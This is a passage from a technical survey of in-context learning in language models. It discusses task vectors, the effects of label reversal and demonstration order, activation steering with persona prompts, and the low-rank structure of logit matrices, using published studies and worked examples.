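The clearest example is the letter task, where the vector usually led to the right letter but not reliably to the right capitalization, as in the worked example. The main exceptions were copying a letter and finding antonyms, at 98 and 73 per cent, which Dong and colleagues take to correspond to y = x and y = −x. The last two rows of the table are less convincing, because the model also did badly on those tasks when given the demonstrations themselves.

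The theorem explains these results less well than it seems to, because it rules out exact outputs, and the top answer can be right without them. For example, merging the two letter demonstrations with weights of 1 and −1 gives the input (1, −1) and the output (−1, 1). The prediction is then (−1, 1) for "a" and (1, −1) for "A", so the correct letter scores higher in both cases.

This trick can't work for the whole alphabet, because the multiples of one vector have at most two different top answers. By the same reasoning, a rank-one mapping couldn't turn 26 lower-case letters into 26 capitals, yet the task vector did this with 91 per cent accuracy. A real model must therefore identify the letter some other way, presumably from the query and its own weights. The experiments do show a limit of task vectors, but rank alone doesn't explain it.

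We can also check the proposal by comparing a task vector with real demonstrations. In a test on Llama 13B, Dong and colleagues made the vectors from ten demonstrations. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Type of task | Vector alone | 1 demonstration | 2 demonstrations | 4 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 68.8 | 69.5 | 78.8 | 84.8 |
| Letters and lists | 86.2 | 73.7 | 85.1 | 88.1 |
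| Translation | 73.5 | 57.8 | 75.7 | 83.3 |
| Grammar | 85.2 | 56.2 | 76.8 | 88.9 |
| Both directions | 50.7 | 44.8 | 56.5 | 67.2 |

The vector is about as useful as one demonstration for factual knowledge, as the proposal suggests, and more useful than two for grammar. Both results are consistent with the proposal, because a merged demonstration draws on ten examples and could well be better than an ordinary one. But "one demonstration" is a poor guide to how much information a vector provides.

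The failure shows that the hidden state at one arrow doesn't contain everything the model gets from the demonstrations. It doesn't count against concept sufficiency in general, because "switch the case" is a very short concept, and anyone who knows it can answer without the demonstrations.

The theory of Dong and colleagues also raises a more general problem for insertion experiments. In their linear networks, task vectors didn't improve ordinary predictions, and networks trained without the arrows did just as well. The vectors became useful only when training randomly removed tokens, because they then served as backup copies of the demonstrations. If real models are similar, an inserted vector could work even though the model normally relies on the demonstrations themselves.

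### When task vectors form

In *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch to find out when task vectors appear. In their main task, linear regression, the network had to infer six weights from examples. Its hidden states had 64 dimensions, more than enough to hold the six weights.

A network with three layers did form a usable task vector. Its mean squared error with the vector was about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for random guessing, though it did somewhat better with the examples themselves. Several conditions affected the result:

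- **Format:** Vectors appeared when inputs and outputs simply alternated after a special opening token. With an arrow between each input and output, as in the prompts of Hendel and colleagues, the researchers found no sign of them. They suspect that language models can use the arrow because they already know what it means.
- **Depth:** Vectors were clearest in networks with three to five layers. In deeper ones, the information about the task seemed to spread over several layers.
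- **Number of examples:** Vectors were clearest shortly before additional examples stopped improving the predictions. After that, they often became less distinct.

Yang and colleagues tested eight-layer networks on regression, a version of regression with a sine function, and an arithmetic task with nine possible rules. The vectors extracted from these networks were almost useless. Even on the arithmetic task, where specifying the rule takes only slightly more than three bits, predictions from a single vector were close to random.

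The researchers then added a penalty to the usual training loss for errors the network made when it had only a test input and the hidden state from one chosen layer. The resulting vectors worked almost as well as the examples, as long as the layer wasn't too early, and the network's ordinary in-context learning was about as good as before. Some networks also did better on unfamiliar prompts. In the arithmetic task, for instance, they adapted much better when the rule changed partway through the examples.

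The same kind of network can therefore learn equally well from examples with or without a usable task vector, so failing to find one in a model is only weak evidence that the demonstrations act through something other than a concept. Training with the extra loss shows that one vector can be enough for these tasks, but only in networks rewarded during training for encoding the task in that vector.

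### Compression and expansion across layers

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *From Compression to Expansion*, examine how hidden states change from layer to layer in ordinary language models. They recorded the hidden state at the last arrow for 100 prompts per task, each with 15 demonstrations. For each pair of tasks, they then calculated

(average variance within the two tasks) / (squared distance between the tasks' mean vectors)

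and added up these ratios. A low total means that prompts for the same task have similar vectors, while different tasks have clearly different ones.

The total fell through the early layers and rose again in the later ones. Jiang and colleagues call the fall compression, because the network brings together prompts that share a task, and the rise expansion, because the network then combines the task with the query to produce a specific answer. They found the same pattern in Llama 3, Pythia, GPT-J, DeepSeek-Coder and Mamba. Mamba isn't a transformer and has no attention heads, so the pattern doesn't depend on them. The pattern was absent from a randomly initialised network and developed during training.

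The layer with the lowest total was also the best for extracting a task vector. Inserting the vector worked increasingly well up to that layer, while the model's answer was still hard to read from the hidden state. In later layers, the vector became less useful and the answer easier to read. This supports the division of labour that Hendel and colleagues proposed.

As the number of demonstrations K increased, the vectors for a task moved closer together, and their variance fell roughly in proportion to 1/K. The distance between the task's average vector and its apparent limit fell at about the same rate. Jiang and colleagues prove similar rates for a single layer of linear attention, assuming the demonstrations are independent.

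They also found that the average vector for each task worked better than vectors from individual prompts. Averaging removes whatever is peculiar to one set of demonstrations, so those peculiarities didn't help on these tasks, and some apparently hurt performance. This is some of the best evidence that information about the task is what matters in such a vector, although averaging also removes the effects of individual queries.

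These measurements may not show compression in the information bottleneck's sense, where a summary contains less information about the prompt. The ratio Jiang and colleagues use only compares distances, and small differences between vectors can still carry information. For example, the vectors for a million staff notes with different passcodes could form a tight cluster, far from the vector for any film review, and each vector's position within the cluster could still identify its note's passcode.

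## Changing labels, order and wording while the task stays the same

Replacing the demonstrations with a vector tests whether a small representation can have the same effect. A simpler experiment keeps the demonstrations and changes a detail that shouldn't matter for the task, such as their order. If the demonstrations affect the answer to a test input only through the latent concept, a change that doesn't affect the posterior over concepts can't change the prediction.

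The same assumption limits how far a prediction can move when the posterior does change. If two versions of a prompt both give the same concept a posterior probability of at least 1 − δ, their predictions differ by at most δ in total variation distance. For example, if two prompts each give "label film reviews" a posterior probability of 99 per cent, the probability of "Positive" can differ by at most one percentage point between them. If a model's predictions differ by more than that, either the task had a lower posterior probability or the demonstrations affected the answer in some other way.

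It is often hard to tell whether a change leaves the posterior unchanged, because the wording of a prompt is also evidence. For instance, spelling mistakes in the demonstrations could suggest careless labels. If the concept includes the answer format, as Wang and colleagues assume, changing "Positive" to "POS" changes the concept by definition. A defender of the theory can therefore explain away almost any failed test by saying that the change must have shifted the posterior. This excuse is weakest for random reordering, which normally gives no information about the task.

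### Random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, found that wrong labels reduced performance very little, even though labels are evidence about the task. They tested six language models with between 774 million and 175 billion parameters, using each in two ways, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. The prompts normally contained 16 demonstrations. In one condition, the researchers replaced every label with one drawn at random from the possible labels.

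Random labels lowered performance by 0 to 5 percentage points, averaging 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. Demonstrations with only wrong labels were still significantly better than none. With them, GPT-J kept 97 per cent of the improvement from demonstrations on multiple choice, though it lost nearly 10 points on classification.

Other changes did more harm. When Min and colleagues replaced the inputs with random sentences from another source, performance usually dropped by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered performance by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted the label from the input. The drop was at most 2 points when the models instead compared how probable each label made the input, since they then didn't have to produce the label.

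These results fit a Bayesian account in which the inputs and the set of labels are enough to identify a familiar task. Wies and colleagues had proved that the inputs alone are sometimes enough. But random labels should still affect a Bayesian's probabilities. Suppose that under ordinary labelling, 95 per cent of labels match the review, and that a prompt contains eight right labels and eight wrong ones. Those labels are about 590,000 times more probable under random labelling than under ordinary labelling. Even a Bayesian who initially thought ordinary labelling a thousand times more probable would end up almost sure that the labels are random.

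An accuracy score could miss this completely. That person would give the right label a probability of about 50.1 per cent, down from 95, but that label would still rank first. Min and colleagues scored only the top answer, so their results don't show that the models ignored the labels. But real models often favour particular labels for no good reason, and such a bias would easily overturn a lead of 0.2 percentage points, so the models' probabilities probably didn't fall that far.

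Wang and colleagues also tested the effect of correct labels and describe the claim that they don't matter as "not entirely accurate".

### Reversed and arbitrary labels

Reversed labels separate the possibilities better than random ones, because they point consistently to a different rule. Another option is to replace the labels with meaningless words, so that the model can't rely on what it already knows about them:

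| Labels in the demonstrations | A model that only recognises the task | A model that learns the rule shown |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Answers normally | Becomes unsure |
| Reversed | Answers normally | Reverses its answers |
| "Foo" and "bar" | Has to guess | Uses the right word |

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) tested reversed and meaningless labels on five families of models, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. They gave the models 16 demonstrations per class and tested them on 100 examples from each dataset. They scored the answers against the original labels, so a model that followed the reversed labels would score below 50 per cent.

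With ordinary labels, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 averaged 90.3 per cent. With all the labels reversed, it scored 22.5 per cent; it would have scored 9.7 per cent if it had reversed every answer. The PaLM model that reversed its answers most fell to 31 per cent. Small models' scores hardly changed, and the original GPT-3 models fell only to the level of guessing.

A strong prior alone does not easily explain the small models' behaviour. If labels are 95 per cent reliable, each reversed demonstration multiplies the odds in favour of reversed labelling by 19. After 32 demonstrations, a Bayesian would keep answering normally only if reversed labelling was initially about 10^41 times less probable than ordinary labelling. A model that keeps answering normally therefore either has a prior of practically zero on the reversed rule or does not update on most of the evidence.

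Large models lost little accuracy when the labels were "foo" and "bar", but small ones lost a lot. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters scored close to guessing, while the one with 540 billion did well. Instruction tuning, which trains a model on tasks phrased as instructions, raised the smallest PaLM's accuracy with meaningless labels by 9.6 points. But it also made models less likely to follow reversed labels. The instruction-tuned models never scored below guessing, even when every label was reversed.

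Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, distinguish task recognition, which is identifying a familiar task and applying what the model already knows about it, from task learning, which is picking up a new relation between inputs and labels from the demonstrations. In their experiments with GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT, recognition alone gave reasonable accuracy but didn't improve with larger models or more demonstrations. Task learning appeared as models got larger, and it kept improving with more demonstrations.

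Recognition fits the theory of Xie and colleagues, in which the task in the prompt is always one of the training concepts. Learning requires a broader set of concepts, but it isn't evidence against concept sufficiency. "Write 'foo' after negative reviews and 'bar' after positive ones" is a concept because it is a short rule that works for any review, and someone who knew it wouldn't need the demonstrations. The passcode is different because knowing the task isn't enough to work out the code.

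Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, report that the two abilities compete during training and that in-context learning tends to be worse when the competition is stronger. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) attributes the abilities to different attention heads. It also describes a prompt that combines two tasks, "France, big → Paris, small". A task vector can produce "Paris" but not "small", which suggests that the model has to infer the second task separately when it reaches the second answer.

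### Reversed labels in later models

More demonstrations should eventually overcome any fixed prior, but they often don't within the length of a prompt. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) tested LLaMA and Falcon with as many demonstrations as each model and task allowed. Averaged over 100 runs, the models usually still did significantly worse with reversed labels than with ordinary ones.

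Studies from 2025 report mixed results:

- **Sentiment:** In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small models' answers matched the reversed labels 51.6 per cent of the time on one dataset and 52.6 per cent on another. That is about what guessing would give.
- **Following directions:** *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) used a task in which the model must say whether a series of steps leads back to the start. With "yes" and "no" swapped, in-context learning did very badly, while fine-tuning on the examples worked much better.
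- **Tasks such as hate speech detection:** *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that every model tested improved with demonstrations of swapped labels, including two with only about 1.3 billion parameters. Transformers improved the most.

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* presents a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero as its main evidence that small models can't reverse their labels. But this rate counts answers that match both the true label and the reversed one, which is impossible, so it would be zero even for a model that followed the reversed labels perfectly. The figures near 50 per cent are better evidence, and they suggest that the demonstrations weakened the ordinary rule without replacing it.

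The improvements in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* may also overstate what the models learned. That experiment counts the swapped label as correct, so a model that knows the ordinary task would do badly with no demonstrations. Demonstrations would then raise its score even if they only made it unsure which label to choose.

Most of these models are small by the standards of 2026, so the results are weak evidence about the largest current ones. If the pattern that Wei and colleagues found still holds, larger models should follow reversed labels more readily. But current chat models are also instruction-tuned, and in the same experiments instruction tuning made models follow reversed labels less readily.

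### The order of the demonstrations

If the demonstrations are independent given the task, their order carries no information about the task, so reordering them is a cleaner test than changing their labels. Xie and colleagues had earlier found large effects of order in their small transformers. *Order Matters* (2025) measured the effect of order in 15 language models and compared it with the effect of choosing different demonstrations.

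For each set of demonstrations, the researchers calculated the standard deviation of accuracy across several orders and then averaged over the sets. They did the same across different sets of demonstrations. Some of the results, in percentage points, were:

| Model | Same demonstrations, different order | Different demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 2.23 | 2.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.19 | 1.55 |
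| Llama 3 8B | 2.77 | 3.93 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 1.57 | 2.62 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.34 | 1.98 |
| Average of all 15 models | 1.97 | 2.26 |

Order therefore mattered nearly as much as the choice of demonstrations. It may have mattered more, because each new set of demonstrations also came in a new arbitrary order, so the last column includes the effects of both. If the two effects are independent, their variances add, and the average figures imply a standard deviation of only about 1.1 points for the choice of demonstrations alone.

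Larger models weren't consistently less sensitive to order. The larger Qwen2.5 models were less sensitive than the smallest one, but the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 was more sensitive than the two smaller versions.

These numbers look small, but a model can give different answers with the same accuracy, as it could with task vectors. Accuracy can also change when the predictions barely move, because a tiny change in probability can switch the top answer when two answers are almost tied. Comparing the full next-token distributions would avoid both problems.

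*Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) measures loss across random orders of the same demonstrations and finds a standard deviation of about 11 per cent of the mean. The paper treats this variation as minor and models only which demonstrations are in the prompt. That may be reasonable for its purposes, but a prediction that depended only on the task wouldn't change with the order of the demonstrations.

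Some properties of a model's answer change less than others when the demonstrations are reordered. In an experiment that copied activations between prompts, *Task Schema and Binding* (2025) gave Llama-2-7B four demonstrations that paired names with sports, in all 24 possible orders. The probability that the model assigned to the right category of answer averaged 98.4 per cent and never fell below 90.7 per cent. Order hardly affected whether the model would name a sport, but naming any sport is much easier than naming the right one. The test covered only one model and one task.

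Wang and colleagues found that the order of the demonstrations chosen with their concept tokens made little difference, except on EmoC, a dataset for recognising emotions in short dialogues. They contrast this with *Fantastically Ordered Prompts* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2022), which found that order matters and that a good order for one model doesn't carry over to another. They suspect that order matters mainly when the demonstrations are poorly chosen. The bound on predictions would lead us to expect this, because changing the order can't have much effect if every order makes the task almost certain.

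By the same argument, order should matter less as the number of demonstrations grows. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) tested this with five random orders of each set. Accuracy varied little between orders on classification tasks, but on reasoning tasks such as number theory, where the demonstrations include worked solutions, the variation grew as the researchers added demonstrations.

The paper suggests that models learn incrementally from worked solutions, so earlier examples affect what they learn from later ones. Alternatively, long prompts may be harder to use, and some orders may put the helpful solutions in better positions. Either way, the result fits poorly with the idea that a long prompt works by making one fixed concept nearly certain.

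A model can give the same answer when the order changes and still represent the order internally. *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) tested 16 models on synthetic problems made up of several rules, which could be reordered without changing the correct answer. The models that solved more of these problems tended to represent the different orders more distinctly in their hidden states, although the link was weaker for one of the harder versions. Perhaps a model has to track each rule's position to combine the rules correctly, in which case the order would affect its computation even when the answer stays the same.

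### Format

In most of their experiments, Min and colleagues presented the demonstrations' inputs and labels with minimal templates, but they repeated the comparison with templates written by hand for each dataset. Random labels again did little harm, and the hand-written templates didn't always improve performance.

Pairing each input with a label was more important. When the models weren't shown the possible labels, demonstrations with random English words as labels worked significantly better than demonstrations with no labels. A random word gives no information about the right answer, but it shows that a short answer should follow each input. This supports including the format in the concept, since the format helps even when the labels are meaningless.

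Format can also affect predictions when it carries no such information. In *BayesBench*, putting the same coin flips in one prompt instead of separate turns visibly changed the predictions of small models.

### More examples and activation steering

In these experiments, a prompt gives stronger or weaker evidence for a task, and the model starts out more or less likely to do it. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) combines both factors in one formula. The formula also includes activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its hidden state while it runs.

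The steering vector for a concept is the average hidden state for texts that show the concept minus the average for texts that don't, multiplied by a chosen strength m. A negative m steers away from the concept.

Their main experiments used yes-or-no questions about whether the model would say a given statement. The prompt contained up to 128 earlier questions, with answers that fit one persona, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. Half of the persona's answers were "Yes" and half were "No", so always giving the same answer wouldn't work. The researchers measured the probability that the next answer would fit the persona.

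The formula for N examples is

log odds of the persona = a × m + b + γ × N^(1 − α)

The constant b is the prior log odds, a is the effect of one unit of steering, and γ sets the strength of the evidence. The probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−log odds)). If α is 0, every example adds the same amount of evidence, as it would for a Bayesian who treats the examples as independent. If α is between 0 and 1, later examples add less. Bigelow and colleagues include this discount because earlier work found that the loss on each new example falls as a power of the number of examples.

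Bigelow and colleagues assume that a logistic classifier can compute the log odds of a concept from the hidden state. If so, steering the state along the concept's direction changes the log odds in proportion to the distance moved, and by the same amount for every prompt. Changing the prior has the same effect, so they interpret steering as altering the prior.

Suppose that b is −6, a is 2, γ is 1 and α is 0.5. The formula then gives these probabilities for the persona's answer, in per cent:

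| Examples | Steered away (m = −1) | No steering | Steered towards (m = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 12 | 50 |
| 36 | 12 | 50 | 88 |
| 64 | 50 | 88 | 98 |
| 100 | 88 | 98 | 99.8 |

Each column follows an S-shaped curve when we plot it against N^(1 − α), and steering moves the curve left or right. Near the middle, a small change in steering has a large effect. With 16 examples, one unit of steering raises the probability from 12 to 50 per cent, but with 100 examples it adds less than two points. The number of examples needed to reach 50 per cent is

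N* = [−(a × m + b) / γ]^(1 / (1 − α))

which gives 16, 36 and 64 in the example.

The fit to real data was close. For Llama-3.1-8B, predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities, averaged over five personas. The correlation for the crossing points N* was 0.97. Two other models of similar size gave comparable results, as did Llama-3.1-70B, which switched to the persona after a few examples. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for traits that the models already tended to show.

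The researchers also tested sentiment labels in which "Positive", "Neutral" and "Negative" had swapped meanings. The formula again fitted well, with a correlation of 0.96. Llama-3.1-8B learned the new meanings, but it needed many more examples than for a persona. The discount on later examples could help explain why models keep using the ordinary labels for so long. When α is 0.5, 32 examples provide less than six times as much evidence as one.

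A correlation of 0.98 is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers fitted four constants to smooth, rising curves, and the held-out steering strengths often lay between strengths used in the fitting. Predicted probabilities can also correlate highly with measured ones without being accurate, as long as the two rise and fall together. Still, the formula captures the combined effect of two quite different interventions with only four constants.

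The results also can't show that steering changes the prior, because adding a fixed amount of evidence would have the same effect on the log odds. The formula works only for moderate steering. When the vector was too large, behaviour broke down and the probability returned to about 50 per cent, even with many examples in the prompt. For phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

For concept sufficiency, the main limitation is that the formula describes averages. Bigelow and colleagues used 100 random sets of examples for each condition, but their formula includes only the number of examples. It therefore makes the same prediction for any two prompts with 20 examples, regardless of which examples they contain or in what order. They acknowledge that the formula fits averages better than the raw data. Averages can follow such a simple curve even if predictions for individual prompts differ widely,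 as Chlon and colleagues found when they averaged predictions over different orders.

### Removing and adding text

Real prompts contain much more than demonstrations. In *Prompting the Unknown*, Zhang, Verma and colleagues (2024) propose a prompt-response concept model for prompts in general. In their account, the prompt determines a prompt concept, which leads to a response concept, which leads to the wording of the response. Their example is a request for an email about a meeting. The prompt concept contains the date, time and room, and the response concept is an email with these details.

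With X for the prompt, Zₓ for the prompt concept, Zᵧ for the response concept and Y for the response, they derive the bound

H(Y|X) ≤ H(Zₓ|X) + H(Zᵧ|Zₓ) + H(Y|Zᵧ)

H is entropy, the measure of uncertainty used earlier. The terms on the right measure uncertainty about what the prompt means, what to answer, and how to phrase the answer.

The derivation assumes that the prompt affects the response only through the prompt concept. This is again the strongest form of concept sufficiency, but it is easy to satisfy here because the concept can include details such as the meeting's room number.

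Zhang, Verma and colleagues also claim that adding relevant information always lowers the uncertainty of the response. This is true only on average. In the two-letter language, the entropy of the next token is 0.50 bits after "aa" but 0.68 bits after "aab", although the extra "b" is relevant. In their proof, they also equate the uncertainty of the response with the average uncertainty given each concept, which leaves out the uncertainty about the concept. After "aab", that average is only 0.47 bits.

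In one study's main experiment, researchers removed increasing amounts of text from 100 medical multiple-choice questions and sampled 100 answers to each version. The less text remained, the less accurate and more varied the answers became. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model given the full text did better than GPT-4o-mini given up to 80 per cent of it. These results show that the models use the details of the questions, as almost any theory would predict. Removing a patient's symptoms changes what the right answer depends on, so the experiment does not test what happens when the concept stays the same.

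Consistent answers weren't always correct, either. The researchers picked five reading questions that all six models described in equivalent terms, then sampled 500 answers per question from each model. GPT-4o always answered correctly, but the smallest model, Qwen2-1.5B, gave the same wrong answer to one question every time. A model can therefore identify a question, misunderstand something afterward, and still show no uncertainty in its response.

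Adding irrelevant text is a better test because it should leave the task unchanged. The original prompt told GPT-3.5-turbo to encourage a patient to do physical therapy after surgery. The researchers inserted unrelated sentences, such as ones about the Egyptian dish koshari and popular sports in Melbourne. They sampled responses and measured how much the responses varied in meaning.

The responses varied more with the extra sentences than without them. Adding another sentence sometimes reduced the variation slightly, but never to the level of the original prompt. If the model had inferred exactly the same concept and used nothing else, the extra sentences would have had no effect.

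Zhang, Verma and colleagues suggest that the model treated the inserted sentences as separate concepts. This is plausible because the sentences appeared in the middle of the instructions with nothing to mark them as irrelevant, so a reader might wonder whether the patient lived in Melbourne. The experiment would be a stronger test if it used a prompt that marked the sentences as irrelevant to the task, and if it covered more than one task and one model. The researchers acknowledge that their model doesn't account for the effects of order.

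## How much information about the prompt reaches the output

Changing a prompt one detail at a time tests only the details that a researcher thinks of. Researchers can also collect a model's predictions after thousands of prompts and count the independent ways they vary. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2026) found in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* that fairly short vectors capture much of this variation. Other researchers have reconstructed entire prompts from a model's output probabilities, which seems to conflict with this finding.

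### The extended logit matrix

A logit is a number that a model computes for each possible next token. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their total. Adding the same constant to every logit changes nothing, so Golowich and colleagues fix the constant by subtracting the average:

L(z | text) = log P(z | text) − average of log P(z′ | text) over all tokens z′

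The extended logit matrix has one row for each history h, which is a text the model might have read. It has one column for each pair (f, z), where f is a future, meaning a text that might come next, and z is a token. The entry in row h and column (f, z) is L(z | h followed by f). If the columns cover every future up to some length, a single row contains all the information needed to generate a continuation of that length.

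Here is an invented example with three histories and two futures, in which only two tokens can follow each future:

| History | "The" + "storm" | "The" + "actor" | "The strong" + "winds" | "The strong" + "cast" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather report | 2 | −2 | 3 | −3 |
| Film review | −2 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Review of a disaster film | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The third row is half the first plus half the second, so the first two rows and the weights ½ and ½ are enough to predict the probability of each future after the disaster film review. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of rows that can produce all the others as weighted sums, and here it is 2.

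In general, if the rank is d, each history has a vector φ(h) of d numbers and each column has a vector ψ(f, z), with

L(z | h followed by f) = φ(h) · ψ(f, z)

The vector φ(h) is then a predictive sufficient statistic for all the futures, which is a much stronger property than sufficiency for the next token. In the earlier example of staff notes that end with a request for "Code:" and a passcode, a summary without the digits would fail on the columns where the future already includes "Code:".

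Low rank is guaranteed when the future is empty, because a model computes its next-token logits by multiplying its final hidden state by fixed weights. If that state has 4,096 numbers, the rank is at most 4,096. This limit does not apply to longer futures. Even if the logits after every text were multiples of one fixed vector, the multiplier could depend on h and f together in any way, so the matrix of multipliers could have any rank.

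### The measured rank

Golowich and colleagues built matrices with up to 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures from random fragments of Wikipedia articles. For each future, they kept only the 50 tokens to which the model gave the highest probability after that future alone.

Any matrix is a sum of rank-one layers, and its singular values give the sizes of these layers, from largest to smallest. Keeping the r largest layers gives the best approximation of rank r. In every trained model, the i-th singular value was roughly proportional to i^(−α), with these exponents:

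| Model | α |
|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 0.536 |
| OLMo 1B | 0.561 |
| Mamba 1.4B | 0.563 |
| Gemma 1B | 0.565 |
| Llama 1B | 0.573 |
| OLMo 1B before training | 0.374 |

If α is above ½, a given relative accuracy needs only a fixed rank, however large the matrix becomes, but if α is below ½, the rank must grow in proportion to the size of the matrix. All the trained models have α above ½, and the untrained one has α below it. For OLMo 1B, the exponents on scientific papers, code, mathematics and ordinary web pages ranged from 0.54 to 0.60.

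But these exponents are only just above ½, so the fixed rank could be enormous. Under an exact power law in an unlimited matrix, the typical error in the logits falls as r^(½ − α). Halving the error would take about 13,000 times as many dimensions at α = 0.573, and about 230 million times as many at α = 0.536. Golowich and colleagues also mention that the fitted exponent tends to drop slightly as they add histories and futures. They expect the same power law to hold for the full matrix, but the exponents are so close to ½ that a small further drop would matter.

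They also measured the average KL divergence between the model's next-token distributions and those of the low-rank approximation. Their chart shows divergences on the order of tenths of a nat for OLMo 7B at ranks from 5 to 500. The error fell as a power law as rank increased, and the curve looked much the same for matrices with a sixteenth as many entries. During the training of OLMo 1B, the error at a given rank dropped sharply early on and then rose slowly.

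These averages probably miss the hardest cases, where predicting the future requires a specific detail from the history, as at the end of the passcode prompt. Such cases would almost never occur here because the histories and futures come from different articles, so a fragment about an airfield might precede one about a chaplain. We therefore learn about a text's general influence on whatever follows it, but very little about retrieval.

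### No sharp cut-off

If a model relied on 20 discrete concepts, one might expect 20 large singular values followed by a steep drop. A power law has no such drop, so every choice of rank is a compromise between size and accuracy. This might suggest, but does not prove, that the model has no small set of concepts.

The two-letter language, which has only two concepts, shows that this doesn't follow. Let d be the number of "a"s minus the number of "b"s, and suppose we take one history and one future for each value of d from −50 to 50. The singular values of the resulting matrix come in equal pairs, whose sizes are roughly in the ratio 1, 1/3, 1/5, 1/7 and so on, so there is no sharp cut-off here either. The rank also keeps growing as we add longer texts.

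The singular values of the logit matrix can decline gradually even when there are few concepts, because logits are logarithms of probabilities. By the averaging formula, the probability of a whole future is a sum of two terms, one for each concept, so a matrix of these probabilities has rank 2. The logarithm of this sum doesn't split into a few simple parts, so the rank of the logit matrix isn't a count of concepts. A gradual decline does rule out a simpler picture, in which a few concepts each add a fixed contribution to the logits.

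### LinGen

If the rows of the matrix are nearly combinations of one another, it should be possible to continue a prompt without showing it to the model. Golowich and colleagues call their procedure for this LinGen. It has two stages:

1. **Fitting:** They choose a large set of other histories and find weights for which the weighted sum of those histories' rows comes close to the target prompt's row.
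2. **Generation:** At each step, they append the tokens generated so far to every one of the other histories and query the model on each. They add up the resulting logits using the weights, apply softmax and sample the next token.

They tested it on OLMo 1B with 50 target prompts from Wikipedia, using 40,000 other histories of 8 to 30 tokens each. In one version these histories were ordinary Wikipedia fragments. In the other, the researchers shuffled all the tokens among the histories, which turned them into nonsense, and did the same to the futures used for fitting. The KL divergence from the true model, in nats and added up over 15 generated tokens, was:

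| Method | Ordinary histories | Nonsense histories |
|---|---|---|
| LinGen | 2.85 | 4.95 |
| LinGen, with weights fitted only to the next token | 10.79 | 14.41 |
| OLMo 1B at the end of its first training stage | 6.46 | 6.55 |
| OLMo 1B with only the last five tokens visible | 17.77 | 17.56 |

In the second row, weights fitted to the next token alone work well for the first generated token and then fail, which is why the longer futures matter. The result with nonsense histories is more surprising. One prompt described an Oklahoma radio station and broke off at "The station is". Using shuffled text as the histories, LinGen continued it with "locally owned by Quad Cities Radio", although other attempts at the same prompt were much less fluent.

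LinGen still differs considerably from the true model. A divergence of 2.85 nats means that, on a geometric average, the model assigns LinGen's text a probability about 17 times lower than LinGen does. For 4.95 nats, the factor is about 140. The comparison with the earlier checkpoint is also weaker evidence for LinGen than it appears, because a checkpoint can differ from the final model and still be a good language model.

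LinGen uses 40,000 weights to describe a prompt of at most 30 tokens. Low rank implies that far fewer numbers could describe it approximately, but this experiment didn't use fewer. The model also receives the target prompt during fitting, when the researchers query it on that prompt followed by each of the 10,000 futures. Only the generation stage relies entirely on unrelated text. Golowich and colleagues suggest that a different model could supply the weights, since the relationships between histories are similar across models, but they leave this for later work.

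### Input-switched affine networks

A language model with an exactly low logit rank is equivalent to a simple kind of network, the input-switched affine network (ISAN), which Foerster and colleagues proposed in 2017. The network keeps a state x of d numbers and repeats two operations:

logits for the next token = B × x

new state = A(token) × x

Here B is a matrix, and A(token) is a matrix that depends on the latest token. Golowich and colleagues also let both matrices change with the position in the text. They prove that a language model for fixed-length texts can take this form, with a state of d numbers, exactly when its logit matrices have rank at most d at every position.

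Each token in the future multiplies the state by a matrix, so the final logits are a linear function of the state after the history. The rank therefore can't exceed the number of entries in that state.

For the other direction, we choose d histories of each length so that every other row for that length is a linear combination of their rows. Appending a token to each chosen history gives histories one token longer, whose rows are linear combinations of the d rows chosen for the next length. The coefficients of those combinations are the entries of A(token).

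The two-letter language again falls outside this class. A linear update can track d, but the logits level off as d grows, and no linear readout from a fixed-size state can reproduce that exactly for texts of every length.

An ISAN can also perform tasks that seem unrelated to concepts. Golowich and colleagues construct one that outputs n random bits and then repeats them, with arbitrarily small error, using a state of n + 1 numbers. A passcode of 20 random bits, which holds about as much information as six digits, would need only 21 numbers. There are more than a million such passcodes, so a state of this size could distinguish more than a million concepts if each passcode counted as one. The passcode prompt therefore shows that a summary of the prompt can't always be limited to a few possible values, but it doesn't rule out a summary with few dimensions.

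### Learning a model from its logits

In a December 2025 follow-up, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty ask whether an algorithm could learn such a model efficiently. Samples of text aren't enough, even at rank 2. For example, a model might output random bits followed by a final bit that usually shows whether the number of 1s in certain secret positions is odd. At any point, the only useful fact about the earlier bits is whether that count is odd or even so far, yet cryptographers widely assume that no efficient algorithm can find the secret positions from noisy examples.

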